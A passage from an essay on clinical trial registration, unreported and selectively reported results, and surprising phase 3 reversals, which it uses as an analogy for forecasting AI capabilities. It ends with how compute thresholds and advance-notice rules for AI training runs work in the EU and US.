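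Commercial databases also listed drugs in development before the journal editors' rule took effect in 2005. BioMedTracker started in 2002, and its analysts collected news of trials from press releases, calls with investors, medical meetings and the companies themselves. Hay and colleagues note that small biotech companies often disclose even phase 1 trials, probably because they need to attract investors. Subscribers therefore already had access to much of the list of drugs in development.

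The stages of drug testing come from the law on drug approval, not from registration. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was safe and effective, and to get the FDA's explicit approval, before selling it. Companies gather that proof by running trials in phases. If every registry closed, they would still have to run those trials, and drugs would still reach the FDA in roughly the same order and after similar delays. Without the approval law, a registry would be much less useful for forecasting. It would show that a company was testing a drug, but the company might start selling it after phase 2, or before any trial at all.

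Registration did make the list of trials more complete. Wong and colleagues warn that organisations tended to report only their successful trials, especially before the 2007 Act. When failures are missing, the success rate looks too high and forecasters expect too many new drugs. Requiring organisations to register trials at the start captures more of the failures. Wong and colleagues rely on this for their path-by-path method, which they justify partly by noting that major journals now require registration.

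They also repeated their calculation with only the records from ClinicalTrials.gov, about 30% fewer than in the full data set, and the success rates changed by less than 2.1 percentage points. That change is trivial for a phase with a success rate near 60%, but it could be serious for cancer drugs, which have an overall rate of 3.4%. Still, the result suggests that a free public source can support much the same estimates as an expensive private one. Schuhmacher and colleagues used only the registry and the FDA's website for their study, so anyone can repeat the work.

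The registry also limited their study. No outsider checks the entries against other evidence, and companies tend to keep phase 1 entries as short as possible so that competitors learn little. Schuhmacher and colleagues had to leave out Merck & Co. and Merck KGaA, two separate companies, because they couldn't reliably distinguish the two in the data.

None of these studies compares the accuracy of forecasts from before and after registration became normal, so they can't show how much the forecasts improved. But the order of events is fairly clear evidence that the approval law first made drug development predictable. Registration then made the forecasts easier to make and check, and probably less biased.

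### Forecasts that change what companies do

Companies also read about their rivals' trials and may act on what they learn. If a rival's drug fails in phase 2, a company with a drug for the same protein has a reason to stop, and if it succeeds, other companies have a reason to copy it. Chancellor describes a large number of "fast-follower" programmes in cancer, and names poor market prospects as a leading reason for companies to drop a drug. The crowding onto familiar proteins in *The clinical trials puzzle* could result from companies watching each other's registered trials. It could also result from companies ignoring the registry and reading the same scientific journals, so it can't show how much registration contributed.

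Filipova and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how many failures such reactions could explain. On average, about 77% of failures had biological causes, mostly that the drug didn't work or wasn't safe, and about 23% had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes. If these labels are right, most of these drugs would have failed whatever their rivals did. But a company that gives up after a rival's failure might record the reason as doubts about whether its own drug works, so such reactions could explain more than 23% of failures.

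Because of these reactions, success rates partly reflect how companies behaved. If one prominent failure leads five companies to abandon similar drugs, approvals will fall short of the forecast even if some of those drugs would have worked. The drugs' outcomes will also be correlated, so a calculation that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

### Conditions for a useful forecast

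Forecasts of new drugs work as well as they do because there are many similar projects. With 100 phase 2 drugs, the standard deviation of the number of approvals is about a quarter of the expected number. With five drugs, both are about 0.8, so the forecaster can say little beyond "probably none, one or two". Only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so a forecaster can't count on surprises at individual companies to average out.

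Drug projects also pass through slow stages in a fixed order. A phase 3 trial typically takes years, so even a late registry entry leaves time to prepare, and a drug's current phase shows roughly how much work remains. A lack of reported progress is also informative, because the next step normally comes within a known time. Wong and colleagues assumed that a company had given up on a project if no further progress appeared within 360 days of the end of phase 1, 540 days of the end of phase 2 or 900 days of the end of phase 3.

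Forecasters use known base rates of success to turn a list of registered trials into an expected number of new drugs. Researchers estimated these rates by following thousands of drugs to the end of development and applying a fairly stable definition of success. Even so, the rates changed by a factor of two within about a decade, and different methods gave very different estimates. A new field without a long record of finished projects would have to guess how likely a project is to advance from each stage to the next, and calculating with those guesses would make the forecast look more precise than it was.

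Finally, a new drug legally needs FDA approval before it can be marketed. Approval gives everyone the same definition of success and a public date for it, so forecasters can check their predictions and correct their rates. Even when a drug's trial results are excellent, outsiders still have the length of the FDA's review to prepare for it.

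## Unreported trials and changed outcomes

Forecasters estimate a new drug's chance of success from the trial results of earlier drugs, so they need those results to be reported. US law requires most results to be reported within a year of a trial's primary completion, but many never are. Journal articles also often leave out measures that the researchers had promised to report.

### Results that never arrived

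*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 Act and its 2017 rule. The responsible companies and universities had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%), late for 964 (23%) and not at all for 1,523 (36%). The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, only 59 days over the one-year limit. Lateness was therefore a small problem for forecasters compared with missing results. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, so the poor figures weren't just due to people getting used to a new rule.

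Companies had about three times the odds of complying that sponsors outside industry and the US government, such as universities, had. If a university had a 30% chance of reporting on time, three times the odds would give a company a chance of about 56%. The size of the sponsor mattered even more, as those running many trials had about twelve times the odds of those running few. A large company can pay people to file results, while a professor with one trial may have no money left for it once the grant ends.

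More recent US figures look slightly better but are hard to compare with earlier ones. In 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, a law firm's note, points out that the agency did not say which years it had examined. If it included many older trials, the figure may look better because their sponsors had longer to report.

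The law also doesn't require reporting from most of the more than 500,000 studies that ClinicalTrials.gov listed by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials that still had no results on the registry more than 395 days after primary completion, and counted only four of the universities' due trials as subject to the US law.

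Some results missing from a registry are reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, but after five years 81% had results available in some form, such as a journal article or a conference poster.

Europe has similar gaps. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), an editorial in a drug bulletin, reports that registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in France in 2021, but only 21% of public-sector ones. Pkhakadze's *Key Finding* (2026) reports that 48% of trials across Europe had results posted within the legal time limit. Companies' better reporting record helps anyone forecasting new drugs, since companies bring most of them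 to market, but companies also have more to gain from hiding a failure.

### What the FDA saw and what journals printed

To find out whether the missing results are mostly failures, researchers need a list of trials that includes the unpublished ones and their results. The FDA has one for every drug it approves, because companies must give it the results of all phase 2 and phase 3 trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) searched for journal articles matching the 74 trials in the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants.

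*In the Literature* (2009), a summary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, reports that the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and that journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as not positive. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 of them (94%) presented as positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

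If the same 23 trials had stayed unpublished but every article had matched the FDA's verdict, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. Leaving trials unpublished therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and favourable write-ups raised it from 73% to 94%. A law that only required companies to publish something about every trial would not have prevented the favourable write-ups.

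The drugs also looked stronger in journals than they were. Their average published advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations on a scale of depression symptoms, about a third more than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% depending on the drug, so readers couldn't correct for it by taking a quarter off every published result. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the unpublished share of trials ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. Even fluoxetine's effect was 10% smaller in the FDA's data, though all of its trials had been published. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld articles or journals had rejected them.

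In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, 7 were reported accurately and 6 were not published. The remaining two were published only in a joint article, which departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out and reported a significant benefit. The share of unsuccessful trials that were reported accurately rose from 11% among the older trials to 47% (the follow-up counts 4 of 37 older trials, slightly more than the original 3 of 36). The published articles overstated the drugs' average effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10.

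Registration may have contributed to this improvement. The follow-up lists a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. The six unpublished trials are among the eight without a number, as one would expect if public registration makes a trial harder to leave unpublished. However, five of the six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so its developers' choices may explain most of the pattern. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought much of the improvement without any new rules.

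*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found a similar pattern for drugs that treat neurological and psychiatric conditions. Among trials that predated the 2007 Act's requirements, 17 of 29 unsuccessful ones were either missing from journals or misleadingly described, compared with 1 of 6 among trials that the Act covered. Six trials is a very small sample, but the registry changed much more clearly, as the share of trials with posted results rose from 10% to 100%. For 78% of the later trials, results appeared within 30 days of the drug's approval, which was soon enough to help doctors decide what to prescribe but too late to help anyone forecast the approval.

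All of these studies start from FDA-approved drugs, so they leave out the drugs that companies abandoned, which forecasters also need to count.

### Outcomes dropped and added

Even a published trial can mislead if the researchers report different outcomes from the ones they chose at the start. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, the last registry entry before that date. They then searched the article and its appendices for every planned outcome. If the article openly declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported.

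Of the 97 primary outcomes specified in advance, 19 were missing from the articles, as were 367 of the 818 secondary outcomes. The articles also included 365 new outcomes that were not labelled as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one fault that needed correcting.

That 87% overstates how many trials were seriously misleading, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to count. The 13 trials that left out a primary outcome are more worrying. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better, but they cite a 2015 review in which eight earlier studies had examined this. Switching had favoured significant results in about half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see which outcomes researchers had measured and left out.

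The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* together received seven and published them all online.

Some editors replied that they had no room for every outcome, but the articles included an average of 5.4 undeclared new ones. Editors at *Annals* made the better objection that researchers sometimes choose a poor outcome at the start, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also complained, with some justification, that registry entries were often vague or out of date. One trial had three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. But the reporting standard that all five journals were listed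 as endorsing lets researchers change an outcome if they declare the change. The *New England Journal* said that it had never required authors to follow that standard, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves.

Each comparison took the team between one and seven hours, so few readers will do it. The time involved may also explain why journals that required registration did not require the reported outcomes to match the registered ones.

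A trial's registry entry and its journal article can also report different numbers. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared phase 3 trials published in high-impact journals with their registry results and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. A forecaster with both documents may still not know which one is right.

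### Fines, league tables and funders

The FDA can charge daily fines for missing results, but it mostly sends warnings. FDA Law Blog counts 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026. In October, the FDA added to its eight formal notices with letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The FDA's table of these notices listed no fines as of July.

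A public tracker estimates what the government could have charged in fines for overdue trials. Turner and colleagues relied on it in 2022 when they wrote that more than $5 billion in fines had gone uncollected. Hardly any company owed this money, because daily fines require a formal notice and the FDA had sent very few.

The FDA's few formal notices seem to have worked. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines and criticises the agency for doing too little, concedes that the notices were highly successful in getting people to comply. But the FDA issued only about ten in five years, against thousands of missing reports, so it has made little use of an inexpensive tool that gets results.

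Outsiders have tried to make up for this with publicity. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs a tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names each overdue trial and ranks the organisations responsible. The institute started it because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance, and was still updating it in November 2026. DeVito and colleagues suggested that such public audits may help until regulators act, but their study could not test this. In France, the public hospitals of Greater Paris responded to a critical report from the research and health ministries by promising to post, by 2028, the results of all the trials they fund, according to Prescrire.

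A legal or funding requirement appears to increase reporting even when nobody pays a fine. The California study compares the 46% of its trials that had registry results with 77% of trials covered by the 2007 Act or by the NIH's policy for research it funds, and concludes that such mandates seem to increase reporting. Large companies probably run a larger share of the covered trials, which may explain part of the gap. The threat of losing grants may also explain some of it.

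Companies also appear to complete and publish studies when they still have business with the regulator. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news item from a society of regulatory professionals, describes the follow-up studies that the FDA requests when it approves a drug. Companies had completed them for nearly nine out of ten drugs with such requests and published most of the results.

Penalties are less likely to get results from a small university team that has run out of money. Fagan argues in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* that they work fairly well for large commercial trials when regulators use them, but fail for small academic ones. He proposes paying researchers a modest fixed sum for each set of results they file. Insurers, drug companies and AI developers would fund this by buying access to a cleaned-up version of the data, while the public summaries would stay free.

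### When missing results bias a forecast

Defenders of registration can reply that without it, nobody could have counted most of these omissions. DeVito and colleagues could identify 1,523 trials with missing results because each had a public entry with a completion date. Before registries, an unpublished trial often left no public trace. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials only because the FDA had kept files on them. This is a good reply, since a forecaster can do much more with a gap when they know it exists.

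How much missing results harm a forecast depends on why they are missing. FDA commissioner Marty Makary accuses companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers at FDA Law Blog think this is true in only a limited number of cases, and mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist.

Suppose 100 trials finish, 40 succeed and 60 fail, and companies never report the results of 30. If the companies forgot, successes and failures should go missing at the same rate. If they are hiding bad news, failures will go missing at a higher rate.

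| | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 trials | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 70 reports, sponsors forget at random | 28 | 42 | 40% |
| 70 reports, sponsors hide failures | 38 | 32 | 54% |

Forgetfulness leaves the forecaster with less data but the right answer. Concealment produces an estimate of 54%, so for the next 50 trials the forecaster would expect 27 successes instead of 20. Collecting more reports of the same kind wouldn't fix the error. In general, if the true success rate is *s*, and sponsors report a share *a* of successes and a share *b* of failures, the apparent rate is:

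apparent success rate = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

This equals *s* only when *a* equals *b*. A 70% reporting rate can therefore be harmless or seriously misleading, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

A complete list of trials limits the error that unreported results can cause. In the concealment case, the forecaster knows that 38 trials succeeded, 32 failed and 30 went unreported. The true success rate is therefore between 38%, if every unreported trial failed, and 68%, if every one succeeded. That range is wide, but the forecaster can see that the 54% success rate among reported trials is unreliable. Without the list, the 70 reports would look like the whole record.

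In the concealment case, 28 of the 30 unreported trials failed, so a forecaster who knew how sponsors behaved could treat an overdue result as a probable failure. This inference would have worked well for the older antidepressants, where the FDA had judged 22 of the 23 unpublished trials negative or questionable. It is less reliable when many honest researchers also miss the deadline, because their overdue results look the same as concealed ones. Enforcing the deadline against forgetful sponsors would therefore make the remaining overdue results more informative.

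Selective reporting could make forecasts of AI capabilities too low, because a developer may prefer not to report that a model has become dangerously capable. This is the opposite of its effect in drug trials, where a company usually wants to hide that its product is weak and outsiders therefore expect too much.

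## Surprise results from fully registered trials

Even if every company registered its trials and reported the results on time, some results would surprise everybody, including the company running the trial, because a drug can look good in phase 2 and fail in phase 3.

FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017) collects reversals of this kind since 1999 for drugs, vaccines and medical devices.

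| What phase 3 failed to confirm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 14 | Darapladib, for preventing heart attacks |
| Safety | 1 | Long-acting olanzapine, for schizophrenia |
| Both | 7 | Torcetrapib, for preventing heart attacks |

The agency picked these 22 cases from a larger pool to cover many diseases and types of product, so the counts don't show how often phase 3 overturns phase 2. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that roughly half of the drugs that get this far fail, but that failure rate doesn't indicate that a drug will make patients worse. In two of the 22 cases, the product increased the problem it was meant to prevent.

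Better reporting would have helped in at least one case. After two phase 3 trials of the lung cancer drug figitumumab failed, Pfizer retracted its phase 2 article because some of the patients it counted as responding had no confirmed tumour shrinkage, and the corrected response rate was lower.

### Torcetrapib

In 2006 torcetrapib was Pfizer's most important experimental drug. It blocks CETP, an enzyme that moves cholesterol from HDL ("good" cholesterol) to LDL ("bad" cholesterol). People with more HDL tend to have less heart disease, so Pfizer hoped that raising HDL would prevent heart attacks. In phase 2 trials the drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, but it sometimes raised blood pressure slightly.

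Some public evidence counted against the theory. People with a defect in the gene for CETP have high HDL without taking any drug. *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down* (Honey, 2007) describes a study that found more heart disease among Japanese-American men with this defect. Later genetic studies, however, found no clear effect in either direction.

The phase 3 trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin alone. The primary outcome was the time to a first major event, such as a heart attack or stroke. According to *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006), the trial was due to end in 2009, but Pfizer hoped to have the drug approved in 2007.

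On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that the company's drug torcetrapib would be one of the most important compounds of its generation. The next evening, the independent scientists monitoring its trial recommended stopping the trial because 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on atorvastatin alone. Pfizer abandoned the drug by the night of 2 December.

Torcetrapib changed cholesterol as phase 2 had suggested it would. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, report that after a year HDL was up 72.1% and LDL was down 24.9%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with atorvastatin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher. Systolic blood pressure had risen by 5.4 mm Hg, and there were signs that the drug also affected hormones. Barter and colleagues could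 not establish what caused the deaths.

Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much torcetrapib would help, but few seem to have expected it to kill people. Daniel Rader, the senior author of the first published paper on the drug, told Honey that there had been legitimate doubts about its benefits but that he had not anticipated more deaths. Only the monitors could see the results, and a month earlier they had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). A law forcing Pfizer to publish everything it knew would therefore not have revealed the deaths any sooner.

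### Dexamethasone

Surprises can also be good. Dexamethasone is a cheap, old steroid that reduces inflammation. In early 2020 doctors disagreed about whether to give steroids to patients with Covid-19. Steroids might limit the damage the immune system does to the lungs, but patients with related infections had cleared the virus more slowly when they took them. Many treatment guidelines advised against steroids, while China's recommended them for severe cases, according to Horby, Lim and colleagues' (2021) report on RECOVERY, a large British trial.

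RECOVERY randomly assigned 2,104 hospital patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. The primary outcome was death within 28 days.

| Patients at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care | Change in death rate, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | −36% |
| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | −18% |
| On neither | 17.8% | 14.0% | +19% (may be chance) |
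| All | 22.9% | 25.7% | −17% |

The trial's steering committee had judged that this many patients would be enough to detect a 20% cut in deaths. The committee chose that figure as a benefit worth detecting, not as a forecast, but it is the best available guide to what the planners expected. The overall cut was slightly smaller, but among ventilated patients it was 36%. That estimate is uncertain because only 1,007 patients were on ventilators, and the data are consistent with any cut from 19% to 49%. Even a 19% cut would be remarkable for a drug that many guidelines had recommended against. The guidelines may still have been right about milder cases, since patients who needed no oxygen got no clear benefit and may have been harmed.

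Other trials could easily have missed the effect. *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* notes that six other randomised trials of steroids found no difference in deaths. A pooled analysis did find a benefit, but that result depended heavily on RECOVERY.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, moved it into phase 3 based on PRIME, a phase 1b trial in which it reduced amyloid deposits, according to BioCentury's *Biogen's lead balloon* (2019). Two phase 3 trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, tested whether it also slowed the disease.

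On 21 March 2019 Biogen (2019) announced that it was stopping both. An independent committee had done a futility analysis, which estimates partway through a trial whether it still has a realistic chance of success, and had concluded that the trials would probably miss their primary outcomes. In a common version of this calculation, *Z* is the drug's advantage so far divided by its standard error, *t* is the fraction of the planned data already collected, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the current trend continues:

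chance of a significant result = Φ((*Z*/√*t* − 1.96) / √(1 − *t*))

Halfway through a trial with *Z* = 0.5, the chance of a statistically significant final result is about 4%, and most sponsors would stop the trial. But that estimate assumes that the remaining data will resemble the data already collected.

In October 2019 Biogen announced that this assumption was wrong. When data that arrived after the cut-off for the futility analysis were included, EMERGE had met its primary outcome, while ENGAGE still had not. Biogen attributed the change to later patients having received more of the high dose. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on the grounds that it reduced amyloid, though many experts opposed the decision. People who followed the trials closely had believed first that the drug might work, then that it didn't, and then that one of the two trials indicated it did.

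The size of the fall in Biogen's share price does not show how badly investors had misjudged the drug, because the price would have fallen a great deal even if they had judged the odds perfectly. The shares closed down 29% on the day of the halt, a loss of nearly $16 billion, according to STAT (2019). *Biogen scraps two Alzheimer drug trials, wipes $18 billion from market value* (Steenhuysen and Umekawa, 2019) gave a higher figure. Suppose that investors give a drug a chance *q* of success, and that the company is worth *D* more if it succeeds than if it fails. Before the result, the company's market value includes *qD*, which it loses if the drug fails. A $16 billion fall could mean a 50% chance of gaining $32 billion or an 80% chance of gaining $20 billion. The same reasoning applies to the $21 billion that Pfizer lost over torcetrapib, reported in The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall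 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*.

### When the stand-in measure improves and the patient doesn't

The FDA did not try to explain each of its 22 cases, but several causes recur. The most common may be reliance on a stand-in measure, which researchers can assess quickly in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Cholesterol stood in for heart attacks with torcetrapib, and amyloid for memory and daily functioning with aducanumab. Benchmark scores play a similar role for AI models.

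As a rough approximation, a drug's effect on patients has two parts:

effect on patients = (change in the stand-in × benefit per unit of change) + effects by other routes

A trial that measures only the stand-in can estimate the first term in the brackets, but the rest has to come from theory. The drug darapladib reduced an inflammatory protein that doctors associated with heart attacks, but it probably failed because the benefit per unit of reduction was close to zero. An executive at a partner company had predicted a blockbuster. In a phase 3 trial of more than 15,000 patients, 9.7% of those on darapladib had a heart attack or another primary outcome event, against 10.4% on a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second trial of more than 13,000 patients, the darapladib group did slightly worse than the placebo group.

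Torcetrapib's effects through other routes may have caused the harm. Semagacestat, another Alzheimer's drug, lowered the level of amyloid protein in patients' blood. But in phase 3, patients taking it declined faster in thinking and daily functioning than those on a placebo, and had at least twice the risk of skin cancer.

Some stand-ins for patient outcomes, such as blood pressure for strokes, are reliable enough that the FDA approves drugs based on them. Researchers learn which stand-ins to trust by comparing them with those outcomes in large trials. Stand-ins are therefore least trustworthy for drugs that work in a new way, which are also the drugs most likely to transform treatment.

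### Luck in small trials

Measuring the right outcome doesn't help much if the trial is too small. In one early study, 44 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, took the standard drug either alone or with lithium. After 15 months, everyone on lithium was alive, compared with 70% of the others. A later trial of more than 200 patients found that 50% of those on lithium were alive after 18 months, compared with 59% of those on the placebo.

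Companies continue with the drugs that have the best early results, and the best results tend to combine a real effect with good luck. The size of the problem can be estimated. Suppose that the true effects of candidate drugs are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and that a trial measures each effect with a random error of standard deviation σ. The best estimate of a drug's true effect is then:

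expected true effect = observed effect × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If σ equals τ in a trial of 50 patients, an observed benefit of 10 points suggests a true benefit of only 5. With 450 patients, σ would be a third as large, and the same result would suggest a true benefit of 9 points.

A forecaster can make this correction for any small trial whose results are public, so the disappointment is predictable on average, but the correction doesn't show which drugs did well by luck. A larger phase 2 trial doesn't guarantee that a result will be repeated either. A clotting drug given to stroke patients reduced deaths and disability in a trial with 399 people. In a later trial with nearly 850, it again reduced bleeding but didn't reduce deaths or disability.

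### Harms too rare to show early

Trials can also miss rare harms simply because they include too few patients. If a harm affects a share *p* of patients, the chance that a trial of *n* patients has no cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A long-acting injection of olanzapine, an approved schizophrenia drug, left about 1.2% of patients heavily sedated or delirious. A trial that gave 50 patients a full course would have a 55% chance of having no cases, and a trial of 250 would still have a 5% chance.

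Short trials are less likely to reveal the reaction, because it followed only 0.07% of injections. If 100 patients had two injections each, there would be an 87% chance that none of them had the reaction. Early studies of the product found no new safety concerns, and the problem became apparent only after two patients in the phase 3 trials became profoundly sedated. The FDA still approved the injection, on condition that health workers watch each patient for three hours afterwards.

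Delirium an hour after an injection is unusual enough that doctors will suspect the drug. Torcetrapib's harm was harder to see because some heart patients die anyway. When Pfizer stopped the trial, 1.1% of patients on the drug had died, against 0.7% of the comparison group. In a trial with 300 patients in each group, followed for as long, that would have meant about three deaths against two, which nobody could have distinguished from chance, even with full access to the data.

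### A known date and an unknown result

Outsiders could know that a decisive trial of each of these drugs was under way and roughly when it would end, but nobody could tell them whether the drug would work, have no effect or cause harm.

The registered completion dates did not reliably show when results would arrive. The torcetrapib result came about three years early because the monitors reviewed the data every month and could recommend stopping at any time. Biogen's committee also stopped its trials before their planned end. At the start of the pandemic, RECOVERY's planners couldn't estimate how many patients they needed, so nobody could have entered a reliable end date. Its committee closed recruitment for dexamethasone on 8 June 2020, and the researchers announced the result on 16 June. A registered completion date is therefore best read as the end of a period in which the result might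 arrive, with more alarming results likely to come earlier.

Even a rough date can be useful if preparing is cheap. Suppose that preparation costs *C* and brings an extra benefit *B* if the result is good, which has a chance *p*. Preparing is worthwhile when:

*p* × *B* > *C*

If the benefit of being prepared for an outcome is twenty times the cost of preparing, then preparing is worthwhile whenever the outcome has more than a 5% chance of happening. People who disagree about whether a drug will work can therefore still agree on what to do before the result is known.

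The British government did this with dexamethasone. It began stockpiling the drug in March 2020, as the trial began recruiting, in case the drug worked, according to the then health secretary's speech *2020 Statement on the Coronavirus* (Hancock, 2020). By June it had 240,000 doses in stock or on order. According to a government announcement reposted by the politician Nigel Huddleston, the stockpile alone could treat more than 200,000 people. Hospitals adopted the treatment on the day of the announcement.

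Speed mattered because the drug prevented about 12 deaths for every 100 ventilated patients treated, after adjusting for age. It is unclear how much the stockpile contributed to that speed, because dexamethasone was already cheap and widely available around the world. Ministers didn't need a registry to learn about the trial, since the government was paying for it, but a registry could have given other governments the same notice.

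Preparing is harder when good and bad results call for opposite actions. In 2006 Roche and Pfizer itself had other HDL-raising drugs at early stages. A company in that position can't both expand its programme and close it, but if it knows that results from a rival's large trial are due, it can put off an expensive commitment until then. The value of waiting depends on the length of the delay and how much the company would otherwise have spent.

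All of this assumes that the result arrives before most people are using the product. Almost nobody outside trials had taken torcetrapib, so Pfizer could contact the hospitals involved and stop its use within days. But European doctors were already widely using the CoStar stent, a drug-coated tube that holds heart arteries open, which regulators there had approved after a small study. The FDA insisted on a larger trial before it would approve the stent. Among the trial's 1,700 patients, 11% of those with a CoStar stent had a heart attack, a renarrowed artery or a cardiac death within eight months, compared with 6.9% of those with a competing stent. Many European patients had already received the stent by the time this result came, while American patients outside the trial had not.

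## What developers must report about training runs, and when

Anyone can look up a phase 3 drug trial and see roughly when it should end, but the public has no similar way to track AI training runs. As of December 2026, no American statute requires a developer to tell even the government before starting a large run. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, since it can require a developer to notify regulators before training begins, but that notice is private. The American laws apply later, when a developer releases a model, assesses the risks of using it internally, or finds that something has gone wrong.

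Most of these rules cover a model if its training run used more than a set amount of computation, called the compute threshold. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but they use computation as a stand-in because they often learn about those abilities only after a developer has trained or released the model.

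### Counting the operations

Besides adding up the work of its chips, a developer can calculate the size of a run from the model itself, using a common approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* counts only the active ones.

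A model with 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters and 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens would therefore need:

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but less than a quarter of the usual American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Belfield gives a similar figure, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

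Reinforcement learning adds to the total in a slightly different way. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The developer then trains on some or all of those attempts, at the usual six. If the model generates *T* tokens and the developer trains on a share *f* of them:

reinforcement learning computation ≈ *N* × *T* × (2 + 6*f*)

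If the example model generates 10<sup>13</sup> tokens and the developer trains on half of them, the round adds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, for a total of 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The eighth such round would take the model over the American threshold. The first formula also applies to ordinary fine-tuning, which usually involves far fewer tokens.

California's law counts the computing power used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the definitions reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack. A series of upgrades can therefore bring a model under the law even if no single run exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

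The EU's count is broader still, because the AI Act's preamble includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the Californian definition doesn't mention. If another model with 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters generates 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of training text, that takes about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Adding those to the 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations used to train a model directly would put it over the EU threshold. Developers could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model under the two laws.

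### The American plan for advance notice

The United States came close to a working system of advance notice under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Belfield, writing while the order was in force, sorts developers' emerging duties into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing their physical and computer security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and sharing safety test results.

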